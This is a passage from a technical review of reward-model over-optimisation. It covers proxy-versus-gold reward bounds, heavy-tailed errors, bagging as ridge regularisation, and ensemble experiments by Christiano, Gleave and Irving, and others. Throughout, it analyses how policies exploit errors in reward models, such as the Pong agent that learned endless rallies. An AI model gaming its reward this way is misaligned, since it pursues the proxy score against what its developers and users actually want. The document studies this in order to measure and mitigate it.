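The constant also limits what the theorem can guarantee in practice. In the worst case it can be as large as exp(2R/λ)/λ, where R is the largest absolute reward, and the bound multiplies it by the standard deviation of the gold reward. For R = 1, the worst-case constant is about 7 with λ = 1 and about 5 billion with λ = 0.1. Convergence may be much faster than this for real reward models, but Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran no ensemble experiments to check.

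Bagged members satisfy the independence assumption only conditional on the data set, because they all resample the same comparisons. Increasing the ensemble size B therefore removes only the noise from resampling and seeds. The policy approaches the one that an infinite bagged ensemble would produce from that data set, and that policy still exploits the bias and the remaining sampling error.

For example, suppose a member's sampling variance is 0.06 and half of it comes from the data set that all members share. With B members, the sampling variance is 0.03 + 0.03/B. Adding the bias variance of 0.04 gives a search bound of 0.91 for one member, 0.78 for ten and 0.76 for a hundred. Adding more members after that has no useful effect on the bound.

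### When the errors have heavy tails

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of values above x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. If the error is heavy-tailed, no finite v exists and the KL budget no longer protects against exploitation. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies achieve arbitrarily high average proxy scores at arbitrarily small KL divergence from it. If the heavy tail comes from the error and the gold reward is light-tailed, the gold reward of these policies ends up no higher than the reference policy's as the divergence shrinks.

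The proof constructs the policy directly. It leaves the reference policy almost unchanged but produces responses with scores above a high threshold x with probability c/x. Those responses score at least x, so they contribute at least c to the average. The cost is roughly

(c/x) · ln( (c/x) / P(score > x) ),

and for a heavy tail this goes to zero as x increases.

Suppose the error exceeds x with probability x⁻³, for x of at least 1. A policy that produces errors above 1,000 once in a thousand responses raises the average error by about 1.5, with a KL divergence of 0.013 nats. If the errors were normal with the same variance, that divergence would allow an increase of at most 0.14. Producing errors above a million once in a million responses also raises the average by about 1.5, with a divergence of only 0.00003 nats.

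The average of heavy-tailed errors is still heavy-tailed, because one extreme error is enough to make the average extreme. If ten members had independent errors with this tail, their average would exceed a large x about a hundred times less often than a single member's error would, but the probability would still fall only as x⁻³. Kwa and colleagues note that bounding the reward prevents the problem, though clipping may discard real differences in quality.

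They found little sign of heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores of 16,000 responses written by a chat model were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that used the best sequence in 1% of its responses would gain only about 0.02 points, with a KL divergence of 13 nats. From this evidence about the reward's tail, they infer that the error's tail is probably light too. A stronger search might find higher rewards.

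A bound can be proved without any assumption about the error's tails, but it is weak. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) includes a bound that multiplies the root-mean-square error under the reference policy by √(1 + χ²), where χ² is another measure of the distance between the policies. For best-of-n, Mroueh's formula for χ² makes this factor at most n/√(2n − 1). With an error variance of 0.1, the bound is 1.8 for n = 64 and 22 for n = 10,000, compared with sub-Gaussian bounds of 0.91 and 1.36.

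### When bad responses have noisier scores

Light tails do not guarantee a good outcome either. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) work out what gold reward best-of-n approaches as n grows, when the gold reward has an upper limit. If the error is normal and independent of the gold reward, the selected response approaches the best possible gold reward. If the error has exponential tails, the gold reward levels off below that, and if it has the heavy tails of a Student t distribution, the gold reward falls back to the average of a random response. But if the error is normal and its variance is largest for responses with low gold reward, the selected response can end up worse than one chosen at random.

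Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, give a formula for problems with right and wrong answers. Suppose that the scores of correct and incorrect answers are normal with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. If correct answers score higher on average but incorrect ones vary more, selection at first favours the correct answers and later the incorrect ones. The highest incorrect score catches up with the highest correct score at about

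n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ).

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 0.7 and 1.0, n* is about 260. If bagging reduced both standard deviations by a tenth, n* would rise to about 950. If it reduced only the larger one, from 1.0 to 0.9, n* would rise to about 270,000. Bagging would help especially if ensemble members disagreed most about bad responses. If all members overrated the same bad responses, σ_w would stay high.

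Kwa and colleagues use this kind of dependence to explain why Gao and colleagues observed over-optimisation even though reward models appear to have light tails. The search bound still holds in these cases, provided v is large enough to cover the noisiest responses. It limits how much gold reward the policy can lose, but that limit can exceed the policy's entire earlier gain.

Such failures may be uncommon at moderate n. Gui and colleagues examined learned reward models on five tasks from mathematics, science, general knowledge, code and instruction following, with 32 responses per prompt. Failures in the upper tail were rare and occurred only in code generation.

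### When the policy leaves the measured distribution

The KL bound formally covers any policy with divergence D, including one that writes very unusual responses, because the sub-Gaussian condition restricts errors on all responses, even those the reference policy almost never produces. No sample can confirm that this condition holds. A policy with divergence D can concentrate entirely on responses with total probability e^(−D) under the reference policy. For D = 10 that is one response in 22,000, and for D = 50 it is one in 5 × 10²¹. An estimate of v from a few thousand reference responses contains no information about errors that rare.

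Gui and colleagues quantify the same problem for best-of-n. If two reward models differ only on the top fraction δ of responses, the average gold reward of the responses they select differs by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ of the reward's range. If one model is faulty on the top 0.01% of responses, this bound is 0.6% for n = 64, which is too small to notice in most tests, and 63% for n = 10,000.

The bound is also harder to apply to searches that learn from earlier scores. Afrin and Shihab extend it to candidates proposed one after another, as long as each new candidate's error is sub-Gaussian with parameter v given everything the search has observed so far. A search that has found a weakness in the reward model and proposes more responses of the same kind violates this condition, because the next error is then likely to be positive. Afrin and Shihab therefore exclude reinforcement learning in which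 the policy keeps adapting to the reward model.

Developers can partly compensate by measuring the error again on the policy's current responses. The ensemble members' disagreement on those responses is easy to monitor and would show whether the error that varies between resamples is growing. Detecting growth in the error that the members share would require new gold labels.

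## What does bagging do to a linear reward model?

If the reward is linear in fixed features, we can calculate both the effect of averaging over resamples and the policy's gain from optimising the average. No formula gives either for a reward model trained end to end. Suppose a frozen language model turns each prompt and response into a vector f of K numbers, and training fits only a final layer of weights w, so that the score is w · f. Averaging the members' weight vectors merges the ensemble into one linear model that takes no more compute to run than a single member. Every member uses the same features, so anything those features fail to capture is an error common to all members.

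### Subsampling as a ridge penalty

Ridge regression chooses the weights that minimise

mean squared error + η‖w‖²,

where a larger penalty η pulls the weights towards zero. (Most papers call this penalty λ, the symbol used above for the KL penalty.) Patil and Du (2023), in *Generalized equivalences between subsampling and ridge regularization*, proved that averaging unpenalised least-squares fits over random subsets of size m amounts, in large samples, to a single ridge fit on all N data points. If m is smaller than K, many weight vectors fit a subset perfectly, and each member takes the shortest of them.

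The matching penalty depends on m and on the variances s₁, …, s_K of the features along their principal axes. For m below K, Patil and Du's two equations reduce to finding the t that solves

Σ_j s_j/(s_j + t) = m,

and then setting η = (1 − m/N) · t. The sum is the effective number of features in a ridge fit with penalty t. Smaller subsets support fewer effective features, so t and η both rise as m falls. For m of at least K, the matching penalty is zero.

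If the features are independent and all have variance 1, then t = K/m − 1 and

η = (1 − m/N)(K/m − 1).

Wu and Sun (2023) derived this formula in *Ensemble linear interpolators*, and it has a geometric explanation. Without noise, a member recovers only the part of the true weight vector that lies in the m-dimensional space spanned by its data. A random space of that size captures a share m/K of the vector on average. The average over many members points in roughly the same direction as the true vector but is m/K times as long.

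With 90,000 data points and 4,096 features, neither half-size subagging (45,000 points per member) nor standard bootstrapping (about 56,900 distinct points) adds a penalty. Averaging has a regularising effect only when the subsets have fewer than 4,096 points, which is less than 5% of the data. With subsets of 1,000 points, the equivalent penalty is 3.06, and the weights shrink to about a quarter of their length. Koriyama, Patil and colleagues (2024) note in *Precise Asymptotics of Bagging Regularized M-estimators* that when every subset has more data points than features, the error of a very large least-squares ensemble depends only on the full data set. Averaging then only removes the extra noise that subsampling introduced.

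Wu and Sun's formula also covers resampling with replacement, using the share of distinct points instead of m/N. If a resample has fewer distinct points than features, the ensemble member fits every point exactly, so duplicates don't change the fit. A standard bootstrap sample then counts as 63% of the data instead of half.

Bagging and an explicit penalty can substitute for each other. Du, Patil and Kuchibhotla (2023) showed in *Subsample Ridge Ensembles* that the best subset size without a penalty gives the same prediction error as the best ridge penalty on all the data, and that tuning both together gives no further improvement. Intermediate combinations with the same error lie on a straight line between the two when the penalty is plotted against K/m. In the example above, members trained on about 1,980 points with a penalty of 1.53 match unpenalised members trained on 1,000 points.

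### What the equivalence assumes

The theorem requires squared loss and holds in the limit where N, K and m grow in fixed proportions. The features must be linear mixtures of independent variables without very heavy tails, and the features' variances along their principal axes must stay within fixed positive bounds. Du and colleagues also assumed that the labels follow a linear model, but Patil and Du allowed almost any relationship between features and labels.

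The ensemble size B needed for the equivalence depends on the quantity being compared. For the score of a response chosen in advance, the equivalence holds for any B, even B = 1, but for squared error it holds only for very large B, with a difference that shrinks as 1/B. Each member's noise is spread over thousands of directions, so it hardly changes the score of any one fixed response, but it adds substantially to the length of the weight vector. A policy moves its responses in a direction determined by the fitted weights, so all of that noise affects it at once.

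Features from a real network will not satisfy these conditions exactly. Patil and Du tested the equivalence on three image data sets, using ensembles of 100 members, and each ensemble gave similar results to the ridge fit it should have matched. They found the same pattern when they passed the inputs through a random layer with a nonlinear activation, although they only conjecture the equivalence in that case. They also show how to estimate η from the features alone.

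### Other penalties and the preference loss

The lasso penalises the sum of the absolute weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. Koriyama and colleagues found that subagging the lasso is not equivalent to strengthening its penalty. In their experiments, averaging lasso fits with a vanishing penalty could beat the best single lasso fitted to all the data. For some ensembles that used the Huber loss, which limits the influence of outliers, tuning the subset size and the penalty together did better than tuning the penalty alone. In these cases, bagging can therefore improve on what an explicit penalty achieves alone, whereas in ridge regression it only replaces the penalty.

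Koriyama and colleagues' theorem covers losses that depend on the difference between a numerical label and a prediction, which excludes the Bradley-Terry loss. With linear features, fitting the Bradley-Terry loss is logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features. Bellec and Koriyama (2024) derived the large-sample error of averaged, unpenalised logistic fits for independent normal features in *Asymptotics of resampling without replacement in robust and logistic regression*, but did not derive an equivalence with ridge. In their main simulations, with 5,000 data points and 500 features, the average's sampling error changed steadily with subset size, so no intermediate size was best. Clarté, Vandenbroucque and colleagues (2024) cover logistic regression with a ridge penalty in *Analysis of Bootstrap and Subsampling in High-dimensional Regularized Regression*. They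 also warn that with fewer data points than features, the spread of the resampled fits does not reliably estimate the true sampling variance, even with the best penalty.

Squared loss is nevertheless a fair approximation when score differences are small. For a preferred-minus-rejected score difference u, the Bradley-Terry loss is ln(1 + e^(−u)), which is close to (u − 2)²/8 plus a constant. The approximation is off by 0.005 at u = 1 and by 0.066 at u = 2. Minimising this approximation is least squares with a target of 2 for every difference. If the two responses are put in random order, each target becomes +2 or −2, which Patil and Du's theorem allows.

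The approximation fails when a subset is so small that the model can predict every comparison in it correctly. Unpenalised logistic regression then has no finite solution, because larger weights always reduce the loss. Suppose the only feature is which answer is longer, and the longer one wins 73% of the time. In a resample of ten comparisons, the longer answer wins all ten with probability 4%, and the fitted weight is infinite. With 100 members, at least one almost certainly has an infinite weight, which makes the average infinite too. Even when every fit is finite, unpenalised logistic regression is overconfident unless the data points greatly outnumber the features, as Clarté and colleagues note. Smaller resamples can therefore inflate the scores of a logistic reward model, the opposite of their effect under squared loss. A small explicit penalty on each member avoids infinite weights.

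### How much a policy gains

The next step is to optimise a policy against the fitted weights w. This calculation and the examples that follow from it do not appear in the cited papers. Suppose that, for a given prompt, the centred features f of the reference policy's responses are normally distributed with covariance matrix Σ. Let the gold reward be w* · f, and let ‖w‖_Σ = √(wᵀΣw) be the standard deviation of the proxy score w · f.

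1. The policy that maximises the average proxy score within a KL budget D multiplies the reference probabilities by e^(c·w·f), up to a constant, for some c > 0.
2. Multiplying a normal density by this factor and completing the square gives another normal density, with the same covariance Σ and mean cΣw.
3. The KL divergence between two normal distributions with the same covariance depends only on the shift in the mean. Here it is c²·wᵀΣw/2. Setting it equal to D gives c = √(2D)/‖w‖_Σ.
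4. The average proxy score rises by w · cΣw and the average gold reward by w* · cΣw.

Inserting c gives

proxy gain = √(2D) · ‖w‖_Σ,

gold gain = √(2D) · (w*ᵀΣw)/‖w‖_Σ.

The gold gain also equals √(2D) times the standard deviation of the gold reward times its correlation with the proxy score. Multiplying w by 0.5 halves the proxy gain but doesn't change the gold gain, because the factor cancels in the correlation. At a fixed KL budget, the gold gain therefore depends on w only through its direction. The same is true of best-of-n, because rescaling every score doesn't change the ranking of the candidates.

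The result is different if the KL penalty λ is fixed instead of the budget. Then c is 1/λ, so halving the weights has the same effect as doubling λ. The divergence falls to a quarter and the gold gain to a half. So an experiment that trains policies on a bagged and a single reward model with the same λ could find less overstatement for the bagged one only because its policy moved less. Comparing the policies at equal divergence removes this effect.

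Shrinking the weights can help by other measures. Wu and Sun report that bagging stabilises the prediction error under adversarial changes to the input, partly because it shortens the weight vector. That error depends on the size of the score, unlike the gold gain at a fixed budget.

### When smaller subsets improve the direction

Wu and Sun's error formulas let us calculate both gains when the features are independent and have variance 1. Let ‖w*‖ = 1. In large samples, the averaged weights have a component a along w*, where a = m/K if m < K and a = 1 otherwise. If E is the squared distance between the averaged weights and w*, the averaged weights have squared length E − 1 + 2a. The gold gain is therefore √(2D) · a/√(E − 1 + 2a).

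In one example, a linear reward model with 4,096 features is fitted to 90,000 numerical ratings whose noise has variance 4, and the policy has a KL budget of 10 nats. The gold reward has variance 1, so a policy optimised against the true weights would gain 4.47.

| Subset size m | Matching penalty η | Proxy gain, very large B | Gold gain, very large B | Gold gain, B = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45,000 | 0 | 4.88 | 4.10 | 4.06 |
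| 9,000 | 0 | 4.88 | 4.10 | 3.64 |
| 3,450 | 0.18 | 4.11 | 4.10 | 2.18 |
| 2,000 | 1.02 | 2.39 | 4.09 | 2.63 |
| 1,000 | 3.06 | 1.20 | 4.07 | 2.34 |

In a very large ensemble, reducing m from 45,000 to 1,000 cuts the proxy gain by three quarters and hardly changes the gold gain. With this much data, the weight vector from the full fit already points in nearly the right direction, and averaging mainly shortens it. At m = 3,450 the proxy gain is only slightly above the gold gain, but the policy is no better. At m = 1,000 the proxy gain is almost three points below the gold gain.

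The last column shows that small subsets make a ten-member ensemble worse, because each member's weights are noisy and ten members are too few to average the noise away. The worst case in the table is m = 3,450, where each member has nearly as many data points as features. Least-squares fits are least stable when those two numbers are close.

With only 5,000 ratings, bagging helps much more in the same calculation. A single unpenalised fit to all the data has a proxy gain of 19.6 and a gold gain of 1.02. A very large ensemble trained on half-size subsets achieves a gold gain of 1.84, and the best subset size, about 830, raises it to 2.01. At that size the proxy gain is also 2.01, so the overstatement disappears. Bagging therefore improves both scale and direction when there are many features relative to the amount of data. A ridge fit with the matching penalty of 3.28 does equally well and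 needs only one model.

### A two-feature example

Averaging shrinks the weights unevenly because real features have unequal variances. Along a principal axis with variance s, it multiplies the weight by about s/(s + t), so features that vary little among the responses lose the most weight. Whether this helps depends on which axes the errors lie along.

Suppose the two features that matter, out of many, are the amount of detail in an answer (variance 1) and its politeness (variance 0.25). They are uncorrelated, and the fitted model gives each a weight of 1. Readers value only one of them, also with a weight of 1. With D = 2, √(2D) is 2. The last row of the table shows shrinkage with t = 0.25, which multiplies the weight on detail by 0.8 and the weight on politeness by 0.5.

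| Weights on detail and politeness | Proxy gain | Gold gain if readers value detail | Gold gain if readers value politeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2.24 | 1.79 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.79 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 and 0.5 | 1.68 | 1.91 | 0.30 |

Uneven shrinkage helps if the weight on politeness is a mistake, because the policy then uses less of its budget on politeness. If readers do value politeness, the same shrinkage lowers the gold gain by a third. The proxy score falls in both cases, so a developer who watched only that score could not tell them apart.

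Under a fixed KL penalty, halving both weights would also reduce the gold gain. With λ = 0.56, the original weights give a divergence of 2 nats and, if readers value detail, a gold gain of 1.79. The halved weights give a divergence of 0.5 nats and a gain of 0.89.

### Why this model has no collapse

The gains in proxy and gold reward are both proportional to √D, so the gold reward cannot first rise and then fall as D grows. It keeps rising if the two rewards are positively correlated under the reference policy, as in Gao and colleagues' case of independent normal noise, and falls from the start if they are negatively correlated. The amount by which the proxy overstates the gain in gold reward can still grow.

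A small change to the gold reward is enough to produce the fall. Suppose readers value detail but tire of too much of it, so that the gold reward is f₁ − f₁²/8, where f₁ is the amount of detail relative to the reference average. The policy optimised against weights of 1 and 1 raises the average of f₁ by 1.26√D and leaves its variance unchanged. With d = √D, the gold gain is

R(d) = 1.26d − 0.2d²,

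which has the same form as the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n. It peaks at 10 nats and returns to zero at 40, while the proxy gain continues to rise. Halving both weights leaves this curve exactly where it was. With weights of 0.8 and 0.5, the peak comes slightly earlier, at 8.8 nats, because the policy concentrates more on detail. No linear reward on these features can represent the readers' growing dislike of detail, so every member of the ensemble makes this error whatever the resample size.

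## What happened when reward models were trained on bootstrap samples?

Most reward models are neural networks trained end to end, and no formula predicts how bagging affects them. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) bagged such networks and optimised policies against them. They used people's comparisons of video clips one or two seconds long to train agents on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. Each task or game has a built-in score, which they hid from the policy and used as the gold reward.

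### Averaged predictors for robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues used a default ensemble of three reward predictors, all small networks with random starting weights. They trained each predictor on a sample drawn with replacement from the data set and equal to it in size. They then normalised each predictor's output separately and averaged the results. Normalising first prevents a predictor with very large scores from dominating the average, as could happen when logistic regression on a small resample produces infinite weights.

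Each predictor also had a validation set containing 1/e of the data, the same share that a full-size bootstrap sample leaves out on average. Christiano and colleagues tuned a penalty on the weights to keep the loss on this set 10% to 50% above the training loss. The penalty limits overfitting, so it probably removed some of the sampling error that bagging is meant to remove.

With 700 human comparisons per robotics task, the policies nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true score. In the Atari games, 5,500 human comparisons gave mixed results. The policy beat ordinary reinforcement learning at the driving game Enduro but never got past the first level of Qbert.

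Policies can evidently learn from a bagged reward, but it is unclear how much the bagging contributed. One variant of the experiment used a single predictor, but it also chose its comparisons at random, whereas the full method asked people about the clips on which the predictors disagreed most. It is fairer to compare this variant with one that kept the ensemble and also chose comparisons at random, though the difference still combines the effects of averaging, different starting weights and resampling. Isolating the effect of resampling would require three predictors trained on all the data, a variant Christiano and colleagues did not include. They show the results only as learning curves, averaged over five runs for the robots and three for the games, and do not discuss the ensemble's contribution.

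Another variant, which used only comparisons from the beginning of training, is more informative about over-optimisation. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which produced endless rallies. Christiano and colleagues explain that the predictor had captured only part of the true reward, because the policy's behaviour changed after the comparisons ended. This variant differed from the full method only in the timing of the comparisons, so the policy was exploiting an average of bootstrapped predictors. All three predictors had learned from the same early clips, so they shared any errors caused by what those clips did not show.

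Three members are also too few for much averaging. If full-size bootstrap samples are treated as half-size subsets, the formula for finite ensembles implies that an average of three keeps 67% of a single member's variance at order one, 50% at order two and at least 33% at every order.

### Language reward models trained on half the comparisons

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, applied bagging to reward models that score summaries. They used people's comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, with 92,858 for training, 33,083 for validation and 50,719 for testing. They also tested the models on unfamiliar material, using 2,284 comparisons of news summaries. The main model had 417 million parameters, and some experiments used models with 117 million or 1.3 billion. Each ensemble member started as a copy of the same pretrained language model with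 a new, randomly initialised final layer, and Gleave and Irving then trained the whole network.

For each member, they gave every comparison a weight of 2 or 0 with equal probability and kept these weights for the rest of training. Each member therefore learned from about half of the comparisons, each counted twice, which is close to standard bagging.

Gleave and Irving wanted to use the members' disagreement for active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the examples that people should label next. They set a limit of 4,096 labels, so each member learned from roughly 2,048 comparisons. For each label, the algorithm drew 16 comparisons at random and picked the one that looked most informative. One version picked the comparison on which the members' predicted probabilities varied most. Another chose a member at random and picked the comparison containing the summary to which that member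 gave the highest reward. A simpler baseline picked the comparison whose predicted outcome was closest to 50/50.

None of these methods was significantly better than choosing comparisons at random on either the Reddit data or the news summaries, and the same was true with 1,024 labels. By Gleave and Irving's count, choosing comparisons by disagreement had helped Christiano and colleagues in around three quarters of their tasks, but those reward predictors did not start from a shared pretrained model.

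The failure may have occurred because disagreement between the ensemble's members was a poor guide to error, because the selection rule used it badly, or because all the comparisons were about equally informative. To test the first explanation, Gleave and Irving used a reward model trained on all the human data as an oracle. They trained ensembles on part of the data, with labels sampled from the oracle's predicted probabilities, so they knew the correct probability for each comparison. They then calculated the rank correlation between the members' disagreement and the ensemble's error.

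The correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36, with 42 members. Bootstrapping raised the average correlation slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant for any of the three model sizes. Unlike Christiano and colleagues' variants, this comparison isolates the effect of resampling, because the ensembles without bootstrapping also had different random final layers. But it measures only how well disagreement predicts error, not whether bootstrapping made the average score more accurate. Gleave and Irving also did not optimise a policy against any of the ensembles.

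A correlation of 0.36 is also not as bad as it seems, because even if the disagreement gave the exact variance of the error on every comparison, the size of each error would still depend partly on chance. If the errors are normal, and the logarithm of their variance is normally distributed across comparisons with a standard deviation of 1, the rank correlation between the variance and the squared error is about 0.45.

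Small ensembles do worse because they estimate the variance poorly. If scores are normally distributed, the standard error of the estimate is 100% of the true variance with three members and 22% with 42. Gleave and Irving suggest that thousands of members might produce adequate uncertainty estimates. But if the correlation rose only because larger ensembles estimate the variance better, an ensemble of 42 already achieves most of that gain.

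### Why fine-tuned members stay alike

Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too similar because they all came from a single pretrained model. They describe a trade-off in which fine-tuning needs relatively few comparisons because it preserves most of what the language model has already learned, but this also keeps the members similar. Using different halves of the comparisons and a random final layer may change little in a network that already represents text in a particular way.

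This similarity would limit how well bagging defends against over-optimisation. If members trained on different halves of the data give nearly the same score to a response, a new set of comparisons would probably not change that score much either. The sampling error on that response is then small, so bagging can remove little of the total error. Any large error that remains must be mostly common to all members, so comparing their scores would not reveal it. Smaller resamples would make the members differ more, but would not vary what they inherited from pretraining.

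Gleave and Irving propose training several language models from scratch and fine-tuning each one, so that errors due to a particular pretraining run could differ between ensemble members. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) tested ensembles of this kind, with every member trained on all the comparisons.

### Random seeds or resampled data?

Researchers working on image classifiers had already found that neural networks can form a useful ensemble without resampling. In *Why M Heads are Better than One*, Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2015) got better results by training networks on the full data from different random starting weights than by bagging. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2017) therefore used the full data and different seeds. They reasoned that a network trained on a bootstrap sample sees only about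 63% of the distinct examples, and that neural networks usually benefit from more data.

The missing examples do not fully explain the result. In *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?*, Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020) adjusted for the number of distinct examples and still found no advantage for bootstrapping over simpler ensembles. This fits the theory of bagging if different seeds already produce most of the variation between networks, since averaging reduces that variation even when all members train on the same data.

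In *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Jain and Bates (2025) measured the variation from seeds and from data separately. For most tasks, they created 25 resampled versions of the data set and trained 25 networks on each, using different seeds, for a total of 625 networks. They resampled by giving the examples random continuous weights rather than leaving some out, so every network trained on the whole data set. Differences between networks trained on the same version come from the seeds, while differences between the average predictions for each version come mainly from the data.

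| Task | Training examples | Network | Variation from data, relative to variation from seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 50,000 | Trained from scratch | 0.11 |
| ImageNet (images) | 1.28 million | Trained from scratch | 0.30 |
| AG News (articles) | 120,000 | Fine-tuned language model | 0.37 |
| ISIC (skin lesions) | 900 | Small network on pretrained features | 0.66 |

None of these networks is a reward model. The closest case is AG News, where the network is a fine-tuned pretrained language model, though it has only 14.5 million parameters. There the data account for about 27% of the total variation and the seeds for 73%. A large ensemble trained on the full data with different seeds would remove the 73%. A large bagged ensemble would too, so resampling can only provide an extra benefit by reducing the remaining 27%. If bagging halved that part, the total reduction would rise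 from 73% to about 86%. But each bagged member learns from fewer distinct examples and may be less accurate.

The data matter most for the skin lesion task, which has only 900 training images. This is consistent with resampling being more useful when data are scarce, although the task also uses a different kind of network. Jain and Bates measured the variation on ordinary test examples, and the proportions could be quite different on responses that a policy has optimised.

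### Would one larger model do as well?

An ensemble takes more compute than a single model, so it should also have to beat a larger single model. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, compared ensembles of classifiers with larger single networks. They found that a single network with similar accuracy on ordinary data could match an ensemble's performance on unfamiliar data and its uncertainty estimates. Greater diversity among the members did not by itself give the ensembles an advantage on unfamiliar data.

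A larger reward model is a serious alternative to an ensemble, because larger reward models withstood more optimisation in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. Running three reward models with a billion parameters each takes about as much compute as running one with three billion. Neither Christiano and colleagues nor Gleave and Irving compared their ensembles with a larger model that used the same compute. This comparison matters less when the ensemble members are small output layers, or heads, that share one language model, since extra heads need very little compute.

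### Newer reward-model ensembles

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty, two of which are ensembles. One ensemble has 20 such heads on top of a frozen language model, and the other has eight low-rank adapters, which are small sets of trainable weights added throughout the network. The remaining two methods use random dropout and a Bayesian linear head. The tests covered language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and three preference data sets, with about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons.

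No method was consistently best. Methods that kept the language model frozen did considerably better when they started from a model already trained as a reward model. The study trained every ensemble member on the full data and did not include a bootstrapped version. It deliberately left out policy optimisation to assess the uncertainty estimates separately.

*RewardUQ* keeps the heads different in another way, by penalising each one for moving away from its own random starting weights. Where the comparisons determine the score, training pulls the heads towards agreement. Elsewhere, each head can keep some of its random starting behaviour, so the heads may disagree about unfamiliar responses. Resampling varies the evidence about familiar responses, but it cannot add evidence that is missing from the data set. For very long answers that no annotator has seen, random starting weights might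 therefore lower an accidental peak in the heads' average score more than resampling would, though *RewardUQ* did not test this.

A second penalty keeps the scores of each pair of responses centred on zero. Without it, the heads could differ by arbitrary constants, which do not affect the Bradley-Terry loss but would look like uncertainty.

Papers do not always agree on which ensembles are bootstrapped. *RewardUQ* lists Christiano and colleagues' ensemble among those whose members differ only in random seed, although Christiano and colleagues describe drawing the data with replacement. It lists the ensemble in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) among those that use bootstrapped data. Lou and colleagues do call theirs a "bootstrap ensemble", but it is closer to an ensemble of seeds than to bagging, because by their description its three 8-billion-parameter reward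 models differ in random seed, output-layer initialisation and mini-batches (the small groups of examples processed at each training step).

Lou and colleagues optimised against their ensemble by best-of-n, using it to select responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A GPT-4 judge preferred the selected responses more often as n increased. Their reinforcement-learning experiments instead used a single reward model that also estimates how uncertain its scores are. With no penalty for uncertain scores, the trained policy won 60.2% of comparisons with its starting model, and a suitable penalty raised that win rate. Because these experiments didn't use the ensemble, the improvement is not evidence of how it would hold up under reinforcement learning.

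Other recent ensembles train every member on the same data instead of on separate resamples. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adapts the method of Christiano and colleagues as a baseline for training policies, but trains every reward model on all the preferences collected so far. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a method for choosing which responses to compare, draws a random subset of its comparisons and trains every head on it. Averaging the heads cannot remove the subset's sampling error, because they all share it.

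### Policies trained on separate parts of the data

Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) ran the closest recent test of varying the data under optimisation, in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. They divided the comparisons into L equal, non-overlapping parts and trained one policy on each part with a modified form of direct preference optimisation. Each policy implies a reward, λ · ln(π/π_ref) plus a constant for each prompt. After adjusting for the constants, they took the lowest of the L rewards for each response rather than the average. The resulting policy gives a response a high probability only if all L policies do.

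Taking the minimum reward across the members protects against independent mistakes. If each of 27 members independently has a one-in-four chance of underrating a response, the probability that none of them underrates it is 0.04%. Training the members on separate parts of the data makes them more nearly independent than training them on overlapping bootstrap samples would. But an error that all the members share can raise even the lowest reward.

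Barla and colleagues trained language models on UltraFeedback, a collection of comparisons between responses from many different models. They measured how often a language-model judge preferred the trained model's answers to the initial model's. With ordinary direct preference optimisation, this win rate rose over the first few passes through the data and then fell sharply. With the split data, it rose and then levelled off, provided that L was at least 2 for two 7-billion-parameter models and at least 3 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The method's best win rates were 76.1% on Llama and 87.2% on Mistral, one of the 7-billion-parameter models, compared with 70.7% and 82.8% for χ²PO, another method designed to prevent over-optimisation.

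These figures combine the effects of splitting the data, modifying the training loss and taking the minimum, so they do not measure the benefit of the split alone. Increasing L further made both 7-billion-parameter models worse, which Barla and colleagues attribute to each member having less data. Their theory, which covers only finite lists of prompts and responses, contains the same trade-off. L must be large enough for the lowest reward to be reliably cautious, but the estimation error grows with L. For one prompt with ten possible responses and a 5% failure probability, the theorem requires 27 parts, far more than the two or three that stopped the decline in the experiments.

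## Do other reward-model ensembles withstand strong optimisation?

Researchers have optimised policies much harder against other kinds of ensemble than against bagged reward models. These experiments are indirect evidence about bagging, and their implications depend on how the ensemble members differed. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. *Helping or Herding?* also varied the pretraining run. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, averaged language models from different families, and Afrin and Shihab averaged reward models from different families. Barla and colleagues gave each member its own part of the data.

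| Study | What differed between members | What the members had in common |
|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues | Initial output layer, order of the data | Pretrained model, all comparisons |
| *Helping or Herding?*, fine-tuning seeds | Fine-tuning seed | Pretrained model, all comparisons |
| *Helping or Herding?*, pretraining seeds | Initial weights and text sample in pretraining | Network design, all comparisons |
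| Rentschler and Roberts | Model family | The question put to each model |
| Afrin and Shihab | Checkpoint or model family | Nothing by design |
| Barla and colleagues | Part of the comparisons | Pretrained model |

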